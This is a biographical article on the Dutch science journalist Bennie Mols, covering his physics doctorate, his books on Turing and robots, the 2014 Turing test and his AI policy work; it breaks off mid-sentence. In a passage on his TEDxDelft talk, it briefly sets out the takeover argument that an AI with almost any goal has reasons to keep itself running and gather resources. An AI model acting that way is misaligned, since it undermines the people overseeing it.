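# Bennie Mols: from physics to science journalism on AI and robotics

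## Physics at Delft and the first years in journalism, up to 2010

Bennie Mols is a Dutch science journalist who lives in Amsterdam. He writes mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), robots, the human brain and Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. His articles appear in the national daily NRC (formerly NRC Handelsblad), in several Dutch magazines and, in English, in the publications of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the international society of computer scientists. He has also written popular books on AI and robots. Speakers Academy, a Dutch speakers' bureau, offers him as a keynote speaker, presenter and conference chair in its profile *Bennie Mols*. His background is in physics, and he wrote his doctoral thesis on small particles in turbulent flow.

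### Degrees

A November 2019 magazine column ends with a note that presents "dr. ir. drs. Bennie Mols" as a physicist with a doctorate and a graduate in philosophy. In Dutch usage, "dr." marks the doctorate, and "ir.", short for *ingenieur*, is the title for graduates of the universities of technology. "Drs.", short for *doctorandus*, is for people who finished a master's-level degree in most other subjects before the country switched to bachelor's and master's degrees in 2002. So the "ir." presumably stands for physics and the "drs." for philosophy, which would place his physics degree at Delft, Eindhoven or Twente. Where and when he took either degree remains open. In the short biography on his blog, Mols writes only that he graduated in both subjects and holds a PhD in physics.

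The doctorate is better documented. Delft University of Technology lists the thesis, Mols (1999), *Particle dispersion and deposition in horizontal turbulent channel and tube flows*, with R.V.A. Oliemans as *promotor*, the Dutch term for the professor who supervises a doctorate. The entry *Bernard Marie Mols* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of who supervised whom, gives the same year and adviser. A library entry for Mols (1999) gives his full name, Bernard Marie Mols, and his year of birth, 1969.

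Bernard Marie Mols is very probably the journalist, but this is inferred from matching details, not stated by Mols. The journalist's own profiles do not mention Delft as the place of his doctorate. The only explicit link is the *Bennie Mols* page on the MaRDI portal, a German database of mathematical research. It lists two papers on droplets in pipes and a 2013 article in *Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde*, the magazine of the Dutch mathematical society, under a single author. That is weak evidence on its own, because such databases can merge two people with the same name, and the page dates the flow papers to 2007 and 2008, which is years too late. But the journalist also has a physics doctorate and an engineer's title, Bennie is an ordinary short form of Bernard, and the surname is uncommon.

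### Droplets in a pipe

Oliemans and Mols described their work on annular dispersed flow in horizontal pipes in a two-page contribution to *JMBC 15 years* (2007), the anniversary book of the JM Burgers Centre, the Dutch research school for fluid mechanics. In this type of flow, liquid forms a ring-shaped film on the pipe wall, around a core of fast-moving gas and drops that the gas has torn from the film. Gravity makes the film thick at the bottom and thin over most of the upper wall. Oliemans and Mols wanted to know what fraction of the drops reaches the top of the pipe, since drops that land there help to form the upper film.

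Turbulence and gravity work against each other here. The eddies of a turbulent gas throw drops about in all directions, and on balance this moves them from places where there are many to places where there are few. Gravity only pulls them down. Mols and Oliemans (1998), in *Modelling of Droplet Dispersion and Deposition in Horizontal Turbulent Tube Flow*, treated both effects as fluxes, meaning the amount of droplet material that crosses a unit of area in a unit of time, and added them. In its simplest textbook form, for a flat channel, the sum is

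J = −D (dC/dy) − vC

where J is the upward flux, C the concentration of drops at height y, D the turbulent diffusivity (a measure of how strongly the eddies spread the drops) and v the speed at which a drop settles. If the two terms cancel, the concentration falls off exponentially with height. Over a channel of height H it drops by a factor e^(−vH/D). The quantity vH/D is the Péclet number, the ratio of settling to turbulent mixing. At a Péclet number of 1 the concentration at the top is 37% of that at the bottom; at 5 it is below 1%. In a real pipe the drops also stick to the walls, so a working model needs a further rule for how fast they arrive there.

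Such a model predicts how much liquid lands on each part of the wall. This depends on the diameter of the drops, the height of the channel and the Froude number, which compares the inertia of the flow with gravity. A common form is U²/(gH), where U is a typical flow speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and H is the channel height. Turbulence keeps the drops well spread in a fast flow through a low channel, where the Froude number is high, but they fall out of a slow flow through a tall channel. Diameter matters because larger drops fall faster. For very small drops, the settling speed grows with the square of the diameter.

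Oliemans and Mols tested the reliability of this simple model by comparing it with two more elaborate ones, for a plain channel without the liquid film. The first computed the statistics of the drops from a probability density function, which describes how likely each position and velocity is. The second was a large eddy simulation, which calculates the bigger eddies directly in three dimensions and follows the drops through them. It needs few assumptions but a great deal of computing, and it can handle only a limited number of drops.

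In air moving at 62 metres per second, the largest water drops that could reach the upper wall measured 70 micrometres in the diffusion model, 100 in the statistical model and 140 in the large eddy simulation. This twofold difference matters because it changes the gas speed at which the top of the pipe gets wet. The detailed models also revealed faults in the simple one. Drops that respond slowly to the eddies spread less readily than in the simple model, by 10% for drops of 200 micrometres in air at 32 metres per second. The simple model's speed for drops coasting towards the wall was 70% too high. Oliemans and Mols could use some of these findings to improve the simple model qualitatively, but the numbers still disagreed, and the pair had yet to do the calculations for a round tube and compare them with experiments.

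The 1998 paper appeared in the *International Journal of Multiphase Flow*. The university's record lists 46 citations for it, a respectable number for a specialised paper. Mols was leaving research at the time.

### The move to journalism

Mols writes on his blog that he loves writing and science, so he decided to combine them. He describes his field as the physical sciences, mathematics, computer science, neuroscience and technology, and adds, "My specialty is being an allrounder." He thinks a journalist with a real interest in a subject can report on it, and one of his mottos is that science is culture too.

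Mols does not say who first paid him for an article, and his starting date is hard to establish. European Science-Media Hub's *Bennie Mols*, an undated profile on a European Parliament site, lists twenty years of experience. Speakers Academy gives the same figure on a page that also carries an article from January 2026, so the figure has evidently not been updated. The counts of his output are also undated. His blog biography lists more than four hundred articles, eight books and more than two hundred radio programmes, while the European profile lists twelve books and so must be later.

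By 2009, Mols was writing long features. In November of that year, the popular-science monthly *KIJK* published his article on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. He described how Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov had obtained it in Manchester in 2004 by repeatedly splitting flakes of graphite with sticky tape. He also explained that electrons move through graphene very fast, as if they had no mass, which makes it an excellent conductor. But they are also very hard to stop, which is a problem for transistors because they have to switch off as well as on. Mols noted that graphene had no applications yet, but he thought Geim and Novoselov were certain to win the Nobel Prize sooner or later. When they won it in October 2010, he reposted the article. He also criticized the Dutch press, including NRC, for claiming Geim, who was born in Russia and had a Dutch passport, as a Dutch laureate.

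The blog archive that includes *Farewell to the Turing Test* (Mols, 2010) gives a fair idea of his range as a journalist. For NRC he wrote about physicists who used an infrared laser to make xenon atoms record a hologram of themselves, and about the mathematics behind a picture of five skaters composed of more than 3,500 small photographs. For *Hypothese*, a magazine of the Dutch research council NWO, he covered the chemistry of the clouds and discs in which stars and planets form. *KIJK* ran an article about a scientist in England who was trying to describe how the brain works in one formula, which Mols later put online in *Het brein in één formule* (Mols, 2013).

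Mols wrote for several outlets for years. *Bennie Mols*, his portfolio page on Journa, lists NRC, *De Ingenieur*, *VPRO Gids*, *KIJK* and the ACM among his clients and indexes his NRC articles from 2014 to 2025. He was still writing for the newspaper in January 2026. In *VPRO Gids*, a public broadcaster's listings magazine, he wrote about people merging with their technology in 2015 and about the internet critic Andrew Keen in 2018. In April 2019 he interviewed the Dutch internet pioneer Kees Neggers for *De Ingenieur*, a magazine for engineers, about why the internet needed a new architecture.

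### 2010: thinking machines

AI took up a growing part of Mols's work from 2010. He had already encountered the subject in 2009, when he met the British cybernetics professor Kevin Warwick, who showed him the scar in his wrist where surgeons had connected a chip with a hundred electrodes to his nerves. Mols's first big AI story came from the sixtieth anniversary of a famous proposal by Turing.

On 25 September 2010 Mols argued in NRC that the Turing test was out of date. In the test, which Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. If the questioner cannot tell which is which, it is fair to say that the machine thinks. The article's headline translates as "The computer is just babbling", and Mols later reused it for a chapter of *Turings Tango* (Mols, 2012), his book on Turing and AI.

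Part of his case was the poor state of chatbots. No computer had ever passed the Turing test, and Mols quoted a conversation with Ramona, a program by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Ramona named lasagne as its favourite food, but when he asked how it tasted, it replied with a definition of taste. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest, drew only a handful of entrants, none of them from the leading laboratories. Johan Bos, who worked on computers and language at Groningen, told Mols that stuffing a dialogue system with silly tricks was of no scientific interest.

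The deeper objection came from Frank van Harmelen, an AI professor in Amsterdam, who compared the Turing test with flying. People learned to fly when they stopped imitating birds and worked out the laws of aerodynamics, and no Boeing 747 would pass for a bird. He argued that research should likewise look for general theories of intelligence instead of copying human intelligence. He still considered a machine that passes the test the "ultimate dream" of the field. The logician Johan van Benthem was more critical. He objected that the test gives only a pass or a fail, and that Turing had imagined a solitary machine, while the world now ran on networks. He was interested in how machines extend human intelligence, an idea Mols later adopted.

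Mols also argued that a computer without senses cannot pick up everyday knowledge by itself. Every child learns through physical contact with the world that a dropped glass breaks and the water runs away. For a computer, he wrote, somebody has to program this in, and a project called CYC had been trying to do that for nearly three decades without success. He was right about CYC but wrong that a machine without senses could acquire such knowledge only through explicit programming, because later systems absorbed a great deal of it from text alone.

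Jaap van den Herik, a Dutch AI professor, cited the article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association and agreed that it was time to say farewell to the test.

Within weeks Mols was reporting on the approach that would undo his point about the glass. On 17 November 2010 he attended a symposium on intelligent machines in Nijmegen and described a "quiet revolution" there. For decades researchers had filled computers with rules. Now they were applying statistics to the enormous stock of text, images and sound on the web, and translation, speech recognition and image recognition were all better than they had been ten years earlier, if still below the human level. His other large AI story that autumn, for the monthly *NWT Magazine*, was about Watson, the IBM computer that was preparing to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*

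Much of what Mols has covered since grew out of that turn to data, and four terms recur in his work. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered artificial neural networks, which find patterns in large amounts of data. A large language model is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT use one. An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps by itself, using software and the internet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

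In Mols's report, nobody at Nijmegen used that last term, but van den Herik, who led the closing discussion, asked the four speakers when machines would become smarter than people. None saw any sign that it would happen within a few decades. The roboticist Nicholas Roy of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said there were no experimental data for estimating the date, and that engineers build from what they know now. He then showed a film of a wheelchair that takes spoken orders and learns what its user wants. Mols liked the wheelchair and wrote that, fortunately, machines do not have to become smarter than people to be of great practical use.

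## Books and talks on Turing, AI and robots, 2010 to 2018

Before AI became his specialism, Mols wrote a popular book on computing, *Opgelost* ("Solved"), published in December 2006. It covers uses of mathematics and computer science, from voting systems and search engines to the evidence in murder cases. He wrote it for the sixtieth anniversary of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for both fields, and the mathematician Lex Schrijver paid for it with money from a research prize. The book was nominated for the 2008 Eureka Prize, and on his blog Mols quotes favourable reviews from *de Volkskrant* and NRC. In it, Mols also asks why computers calculate so much faster than people while people are so much better at recognising faces, a contrast on which he based a whole book six years later.

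### Turings tango

Nieuw Amsterdam published *Turings tango* in March 2012, the centenary year of Turing's birth. The subtitle translates as "why humans remain the computer's master". Mols interviewed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Henry Markram, and Ray Kurzweil, among others. In *2012: the international Alan Turing Year*, Mols (2011) announced the book as the first journalistic account of the search for thinking machines, a claim that overlooks Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979).

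Mols structures the book around Turing's life. He starts with a marathon in August 1947, which Turing finished in 2 hours and 46 minutes, and then goes back to the Turing machine of 1936. This is an imaginary device with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads, writes and erases ones and zeros, and a table of instructions for the head. Turing used it to prove that no general method can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Mols explains that the design already has the basic parts of a modern computer, and that the proof means there are problems that no machine following logical rules can solve.

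The last chapter, which Mols put online in English in 2013 as *Turing's Apple*, covers Turing's final years. In 1952 Turing reported a burglary, and the police discovered that he was having an affair with a man. A court convicted him, and he chose hormone treatment over prison. By then he was working on how living things get their shape. He modelled two chemicals that react and spread along a ring of cells, and calculated that bulges would appear, like the first tentacles of the freshwater animal Hydra. He died of cyanide poisoning on 7 June 1954. Mols speculates that with a few more decades Turing would have stopped regarding the brain as a computer, and sees a hint of this in Turing's turn to biology. That work could equally hint at the opposite, because Turing was reducing a living thing to equations and solving them on a computer.

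Mols's thesis is that machine intelligence will stay different from human intelligence and will never overtake it, because computers "don't descend from the apes". He sets out the argument in three steps:

1. A computer can talk and think like a human only if it can take part in the same life as humans.
2. It cannot, because it does not move around in the world and its abilities are not rooted in a body, in nature or in a social group.
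3. So a computer can never think and talk like humans.

For the first step, he points to slang and to catchphrases from Dutch television comedy, which people use more to signal a shared sense of humour than to state anything. He also mentions foreign visitors to Amsterdam who walk on the cycle paths and do not recognise the sound of a bicycle bell. He admits that a robot with senses and a body could in theory share our life, but compares this to the theoretical possibility of world peace tomorrow.

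The first step of his argument has turned out to be wrong, at least for talking. Language models learned to use slang and catchphrases from text alone, without the life experience behind them, just as they did with the everyday knowledge in his 2010 article. Mols also predicted that computers would never write a novel or a film script. They now write both, whatever one thinks of the quality. Whether they think like humans is a harder question, but there is also a problem with his inference that a machine that cannot do so cannot surpass human intelligence. In his own introduction, he describes how the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by brute calculation, with no feeling for the game, so a machine can evidently beat a human without thinking like one.

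Kurzweil gave a related answer when Mols put the line about the apes to him in New York in 2011. He said that computers come from people and people come from apes, so it is all one evolution. He also said, correctly, that computers were catching up in the areas where people were still better.

Mols's practical advice has aged better. He wanted to replace the Turing test with what he called the Turing tango, the search for the combination of human and computer that works best. He counted search engines, car navigation, the autopilot and the robot vehicles on Mars as good examples, and robot pets for the elderly as bad ones. He described a Dutch nursing home where a woman asked a robot cat to speak up, and it kept answering that it did not understand her. Paro, a furry robot seal, was better at seeming to pay attention, but Mols objected that this was only an illusion of contact. He drew on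 the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who found that most older people would rather talk to a person, and that they liked the researchers' attention more than anything else in her sessions.

The reviews Mols lists on his blog are nearly all favourable. Martijn van Calmthout of *de Volkskrant* found the book very instructive and a well-written tirade against technologists who get carried away. *De Standaard* gave it five stars, and Max Pam gave it three in *HP/De Tijd* and called it cheerful. Mols looked for an English publisher, but the European Science-Media Hub still lists the book as available only in Dutch.

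### The one thing computers will never do

Mols gave several talks about the book in 2012, including a children's lecture on whether a robot looks in the mirror every morning. On 5 October he spoke at TEDxDelft on "The one thing computers and robots will never be able to do". The speaker page, TEDxDelft's *The one thing computers and robots will never be able to do* (2012), lists his physics studies in Eindhoven, his philosophy studies in Amsterdam and his 1999 doctorate in Delft.

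The one thing is apparently to want offspring. The organisers titled their write-up *Robots have no urge to reproduce* (TEDxDelft, 2012). Mols reasoned that evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, and that it has hardly changed in 100,000 years. Computers, he said, are faster, do not get tired and make fewer mistakes, but lack this drive. He added that they are not creative, do not get depressed or drink whisky, and will never invent new mathematics. He concluded that they would never take over the world and that AI would only enhance human intelligence. He gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot tell whether to keep a scrap of paper it finds on the floor.

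As a claim about biology, this still holds in 2026, because no AI system has a body that natural selection has shaped for reproduction. The claim about mathematics no longer holds, because AI systems have proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The lack of an urge to reproduce is also weak reassurance about a takeover. People who fear one usually argue that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and gather resources to reach that goal. That argument doesn't depend on a biological drive, and the talk, as TEDxDelft reported it, does not address it.

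### A judge at the Royal Society

On 7 June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death, Mols was one of thirty judges in a Turing test that the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London. The organiser was Kevin Warwick, the professor who in 2009 had shown Mols the scar from his implant.

Each judge had five sessions of five minutes. In each session, the judge typed to two hidden partners at once and then decided which was human. Five chatbots took part, and each judge chatted with each of them once. Mols described one of his sessions in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He asked about the war in Ukraine, and his partner promised to get back to him the next day. It then mentioned its "makers" in an answer that was too long and came too quickly for a human to have typed. When he asked for its favourite memory, the partner, a chatbot called Elbot, replied that it favoured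 complete impartiality. On the day, Mols (2014) was "pretty sure" that he had identified four of the five chatbots.

The pass mark comes from a remark by Turing in 1950. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, compared with 50% by guessing. The organisers turned this into a rule that a program passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time. One program, Eugene Goostman, fooled 10 of the 30 judges, or 33%, and University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced the first pass ever. If it had fooled one judge fewer, Eugene would have failed. With only 30 trials, the program's true success rate could have been anywhere from about 19% to 51%, by the usual 95% margin.

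Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, rejected the announcement. In Imperial's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, he points out that the 30% was Turing's forecast, not a pass mark. Turing's standard was that judges should be wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man and a woman play the game. Shanahan also thought five minutes was far too short. Eugene was presented as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its English and its ignorance. Its developer, Vladimir Veselov, said the age made it reasonable for Eugene not to know everything. Shanahan added that by such loose rules, a program called PARRY had already passed in 1972, when 48% of psychiatrists mistook it for a patient with schizophrenia.

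Warwick and Shah's *Can machines think?* defended the result as the first pass on unrestricted conversation. But they counted a judge as fooled if the judge could not say for certain which partner was the machine. The university had described the result as convincing people that Eugene was human, which is harder to achieve.

Mols accepted that Eugene had passed but thought it mattered little. He took the 30% threshold for Turing's own criterion, as he had in *Turings tango*, and called it arbitrary and rather low. As in his 2010 article, he complained about tricks and the all-or-nothing verdict. He added that the test had no exact rules and that Turing had hoped for a machine that learns like a child. Speakers Academy still advertises the event as the first Turing test that a computer passed, without mentioning the dispute.

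Language models have since done much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the same five-minute format and found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a humanlike persona. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges did no better than chance in Finnish. But when Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) kept more strictly to Turing's instructions in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, only one participant misidentified the model. Mols had written in 2012 that if a computer ever passed, it would be by tricks. That is a fair description of Eugene. GPT-4.5 also played a part, but it did so using a general ability with language, which Mols had not expected a machine without a body to acquire.

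### Robots as workmates

Mols's next books after the London test were about robots. He wrote *Robotics for future presidents* with the journalists Bram Vermeer and Bas den Hond, and Delft University of Technology presented it at its anniversary on 8 January 2016. The university's robotics institute commissioned the book, so it is partly a showcase for the institute. It consists mainly of interviews with leading experts, who, according to the university's record, discuss what people will gain and lose as robots spread. Some were cautious. John Leonard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that driving a car through California without human help was impressive but "cheating a little bit", and suggested trying Boston in winter.

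*Leven met robots* ("Living with robots"), a free e-book in Dutch and English, followed later in 2016. Mols made it with Vermeer and the radio presenter Karin van den Boogaert, and it combines articles with videos and podcast debates. The Dutch Journalism Fund and RoboValley, a robotics organisation linked to the Delft institute, supported it. Vermeer wrote in it that the argument over how many jobs would disappear had crowded out better questions, such as who is responsible when a car decides by itself to overtake, or when a care robot sets its own priorities.

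*Hallo robot*, which Mols wrote with Nieske Vergunst, appeared in Dutch in 2017. Canbury Press published the English edition in October 2018, and there is also a Chinese edition. Mols and Vergunst talked to robot builders, psychologists, economists, people who work with robots every day, and a comedian. According to the table of contents at Simon & Schuster, the distributor, the book opens with a short history of robots and then covers their abilities one by one, starting with the senses. A robot has to learn to recognise objects in camera images, but it can also feel its way with whiskers and listen with electronic ears. Its brain can be kept as simple as an insect's, or it can learn by trial and error, repeating the movements that worked. A chapter on emotions covers robots that work out how a person feels and robots that express emotions to make people respond to them. The chapters on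 movement cover walking on two legs, gripping, and swarms that map a building close to collapse with no robot in charge.

The publisher's description, which Mols also put on his blog, opens with the fear that robots could take half of our jobs or even wipe us out, and questions both. The book favours "co-bots", which work next to people, and discusses what the best ratio of robots to humans is. The description is more positive about robots in care than *Turings tango*. It says robots could soon "keep our parents company in old age", whereas in 2012 Mols thought a machine could not give company.

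In *We need more realism in communicating AI and robotics*, an essay for an AI conference that same October, Mols (2018) explained why he wrote the book. He complained that AI had a long history of exaggerated promises. His main example was Watson, IBM's quiz computer. In the TEDx talk he had said that Watson could help doctors make better diagnoses. In the essay he reported that IBM had dismissed two-thirds of its Watson Health division, though he still expected AI to improve health care in the long run. He compared AI to a laser, very powerful in a very narrow area, and human intelligence to a light bulb, which is weaker but lights up much more. He called utopia and a takeover by machines "equally improbable".

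That last judgement depends on the laser comparison, which no longer fits because a single language model can now write software, translate, tutor and do mathematics. Mols also argued that people remain responsible for even a very smart machine because they design, build and program it. This is a good argument about who should be held responsible, but it does not show that people will be able to control the machine.

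The science writer Brian Clegg (2018) gave *Hallo Robot* three stars and found it too optimistic, though Mols may have wanted realism. He thought the book was attractive, rarely dull and best for teenagers, but a little superficial. He wrote that where it admits robots cannot do something, it nearly always adds that they will get better. The section on self-driving cars bothered him most. One interviewee expects the turning point to come when these cars are ten times safer than human drivers. Clegg calculated that they would still kill about 4,000 people a year in the United States, each with relatives who could sue the manufacturer. The book does not discuss the consequences.

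Mols had taken the same reassuring position in a talk on 9 April 2018, between the Dutch and English editions. The talk was titled "Have no fear: the robots are here!"

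## Reporting, policy work and moderating, 2019 to 2024

### Advice on AI policy

Six months after that talk, on 2 October 2018, Mols spoke at the meeting where the WRR, the Dutch government's scientific council, started a project on AI. The cabinet had asked the council for advice on how AI would affect public values. According to WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), more than seventy people from ministries, companies, universities and advisory bodies came, and the prime minister attended the first part.

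Mols was the last of three speakers. The Netherlands had no national AI strategy yet, so he looked at the priorities of countries that had one. They all wanted as much benefit from AI as possible at the lowest cost and risk, but their approaches differed. China wanted to lead the world in AI innovation by 2030, and its government and industry worked closely together. The United States also wanted to lead but left innovation to the market. Germany planned to concentrate on AI for industry, while Britain and France had attracted research centres of the big technology companies. Mols saw an opportunity for Europe to find a middle way between China and the United States if EU countries worked together.

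He advised the government to talk about humans and machines working together, not competing. He also wanted people without a technical background to help develop AI, because its effects depend on the setting in which people use it. He called for democratic control because, he argued, AI can help find the best solution but people have to decide what counts as best.

The talk and the working paper that followed, *Internationaal AI-beleid* ("International AI policy"), had the same subtitle, "Dumb data, smart computers and wise people". The WRR published the paper on 12 June 2019. Mols wrote it as an independent expert, according to the note under his magazine column *Slim, slimmer, slimst* (Mols, 2019).

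He returned to the middle way in February 2021, in an article for *De Ingenieur*. Europe had 50% more AI researchers than the United States but attracted only 8% of private investment in AI, compared with 46% for the United States and 36% for China. Holger Hoos, a professor in Leiden, told him that Europe could not lead the world in regulation without also leading in research and technology. Mols concluded that the EU was so far better at regulating AI than at developing it. The EU has since adopted the AI Act but postponed the law's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

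### Writing for international readers

Mols had written for the ACM about his day as a Turing test judge in 2014. The articles filed under the society's name on his blog run from a June 2019 interview about algorithms in journalism to *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* in December 2025 (Mols, 2025). Many are interviews with a single researcher. In Seattle he talked to Yejin Choi, who was trying to teach machines common sense. Marleen Huysman in Amsterdam told him how her group spends months or even years inside an organisation to see what a new AI system changes. He wrote about Sander Bohté, whose team had found a way to train networks of artificial neurons that communicate in short pulses, like brain cells. This could make speech recognition and similar applications 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient.

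Mols was writing for the European Science-Media Hub by November 2022, when it published his interview with Mieke De Ketelaere of Vlerick Business School in Belgium. She complained that engineers, managers and lawyers all meant something different by AI, and called for "AI translators" who could explain them to one another. The hub also lists two pieces by Mols on AI in journalism, one an interview with the law professor Natali Helberger.

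Several of the ACM articles come from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, an annual week in Germany where 200 young researchers meet winners of the main prizes in mathematics and computer science. In October 2021, Mols reported in Communications of the ACM on a debate there about whether AI could make scientific discoveries. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that had greatly improved the prediction of a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, prompted the debate.

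Jeff Dean of Google said two types of problem suit AI. In one, scientists have a slow computer simulation, for example of molecules. They use its results to train a machine learning model, which then approximates the simulation up to 300,000 times faster. In the other, a program proposes solutions, a calculation scores them, and the program uses the scores to make better proposals. Dean said a machine could run 100,000 experiments in a weekend this way, while a human might manage a few hundred.

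The sociologist Harry Collins was more sceptical. He had spent 45 years following the physicists who detected gravitational waves, and had seen them quarrel, resign and get fired. They succeeded because they learned in small meetings whom to trust. Collins thought computers could not imitate this, because even the best deep learning systems were "essentially individualistic". Dean replied that people also find it hard to judge what is trustworthy, and that a neural network can learn to send each question to the right specialised part of itself. This does not really answer Collins, since the parts of a network do not have to decide whether to believe one another.

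Dafna Shahaf, a computer scientist in Jerusalem, builds programs that look for analogies, such as an invention in a distant field that solves a similar problem. She wondered how computers could acquire a researcher's intuition for which questions are worth pursuing.

Dean's second type describes much of what has happened in mathematics since. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to trust the agents. Collins's objection is stronger in fields like his own, where no such check exists. There is partial progress on Shahaf's question. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently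 than human experts on eight AI research tasks. But the researchers had set the tasks, and it is easier to choose a good experiment than a good question.

### Digital humanism and the late car

Mols (2021) summed up his general view as "digital humanism" in a March 2021 podcast, *The story of Artificial Intelligence with Bennie Mols*. He gave it three components: people should have more power over technology, more digital skills and equal opportunities to use it; technology should become more human; and the future belongs to the people who work best together with AI. He called this combination of people and AI hybrid intelligence, a new name for the Turing tango of his 2012 book. The first and last components can conflict, because equal opportunities to use AI will not help people who turn out to be bad at it if the future belongs to those who are best at it.

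He found an example of hybrid intelligence in Bonn that October, when an orchestra played a tenth symphony that musicians and AI had completed from Beethoven's sketches. Mols (2021), in *Beethovens 10e symfonie voltooid met hulp van AI*, admitted that he had mistaken the opening notes, which were Beethoven's own, for an AI gimmick using the famous motif from the Fifth. He wrote that he had failed the musical Turing test, but he still thought the piece lacked Beethoven's genius and sounded too much like a mixture of existing music.

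Mols also wrote a book chapter on the political side of digital humanism with Virginia Dignum, a professor who works on responsible AI. They argued that citizens should decide democratically what kind of society they want, and that engineers should then build technology to suit it. They also warned that AI can take over decisions people used to make for themselves, and so weaken the self-determination that democracy depends on.

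In another 2021 interview, for an NRC podcast, Mols explained why the fully self-driving car had not arrived. He said that driving safely always and everywhere takes much more general intelligence than many people realise. He had described the problem for the ACM a year earlier, after talking to Dariu Gavrila of Delft University of Technology. Companies were testing their cars in Phoenix, Arizona, which has wide roads and relatively few cyclists. In the centre of Amsterdam, a car has to work out whether a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road has seen it, and what a woman with a child on the back of her bicycle is about to do.

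This is a good explanation of the delay, but a useful robot taxi does not have to meet the high standard of "always and everywhere". In June 2024 Mols still wrote that the fully self-driving car was far away. By then the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix and San Francisco. It had made the problem easier by limiting where its cars drive.

### Slim, slimmer, slimst

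Hybrid intelligence is also the theme of *Slim, slimmer, slimst* ("Smart, smarter, smartest"), a 100-page pocket book published on 31 May 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a popular topic. Max Welling, a professor of machine learning in Amsterdam, received the first copy. Mols had used the same title for his column in 2019. In February 2021 he announced a book on what everyone should know about AI, due that November, which was probably the same project.

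The subtitle translates as "How artificial intelligence gives humans a turbo boost". Mols asks what AI and people each do better than the other, and how the two can work together in science, music, painting and writing. He also asks whether we should fear that a superintelligent AI will take over the world. The reviewer for the science website *Kennislink* liked how he debunked the "breathless" doom stories, and *De Ingenieur* recommended the book to readers overwhelmed by bad news about AI.

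Mols had already made the core of the argument in his 2019 column. Computers can process far more information than people, he argued, but people learn from fewer examples, have common sense and use the same brain to learn football, the violin and a new language. He would therefore rather have a doctor who works with a smart computer than one who does not. He added that a new machine changes the work of the people around its user, such as the assistants beside a surgical robot.

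In an October 2023 article for the government magazine *iBestuur*, Mols described taxi drivers in Tokyo who used an AI system that predicted where customers would be. Inexperienced drivers became 14% more productive, while very experienced ones did not improve, so the system reduced the difference between them. He also cited research at Stanford in which an algorithm matched refugees to places where they were likely to find work. He wrote that the algorithm raised their chances by 40% in the United States and 70% in Switzerland, but the researchers had calculated these gains from records of earlier placements and had not yet placed refugees this way.

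There is also evidence against the general claim that humans and AI do best together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be better than people in more cases.

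### First aid for AI news

In June 2024 Mols wrote *Eerste hulp bij de duiding van AI-nieuws* ("First aid for interpreting AI news"), a guide for the Dutch association for science journalism and communication. He had seen AI make spectacular progress since 2010, but also a lot of bragging. He blamed the bragging on people who misjudged how messy the world is outside the laboratory and underestimated human intelligence.

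The guide has four lists. The first covers the basics, from Turing's 1950 test to ChatGPT, and explains the two main branches of AI. Machine reasoning follows logical rules and suits problems people can spell out, such as planning a route. Machine learning suits problems that are hard to put into rules but have many examples to learn from, such as recognising a face.

The second list is about myths. Mols thinks the biggest mistake is to treat AI as if it were human intelligence. He also rejects the ideas that AI is a fad, that it is not intelligent at all, that AGI is near, and that a system that can do one thing today will soon do the next. He warns that the last five to ten per cent of a problem is often the hardest. On the claim that AI discriminates, he says that it can but does not have to, and that prejudice is harder to remove from people than from machines.

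One of the "thinking tools" in the third list is to follow the money, since companies have large commercial interests in AI news and scientists often exaggerate their results because they need funding. Another is to distrust AI experts who make bold claims about other fields, and to check with people who know those fields. Mols gives two examples, Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists and Stephen Hawking on AI as a danger to humanity. Hawking doesn't fit the rule, because he was a physicist talking about AI. The rule also gives no reason to dismiss warnings about AI from Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. Mols's list of risks includes errors, bias, lost jobs, disinformation and shifts of power, but not the loss of human control over AI.

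The fourth list comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who drew up six questions for journalists to ask about claimed successes of AI. Hinton's prediction is a good case to try them on. In 2016 he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and he said that there was no longer any need to train new ones. He added that it might take ten years, which Mols leaves out. In November 2024 Mols looked at what had become of the prediction in an article on AI in hospitals for LAB42, a hub of the University of Amsterdam. It supplies most of the answers:

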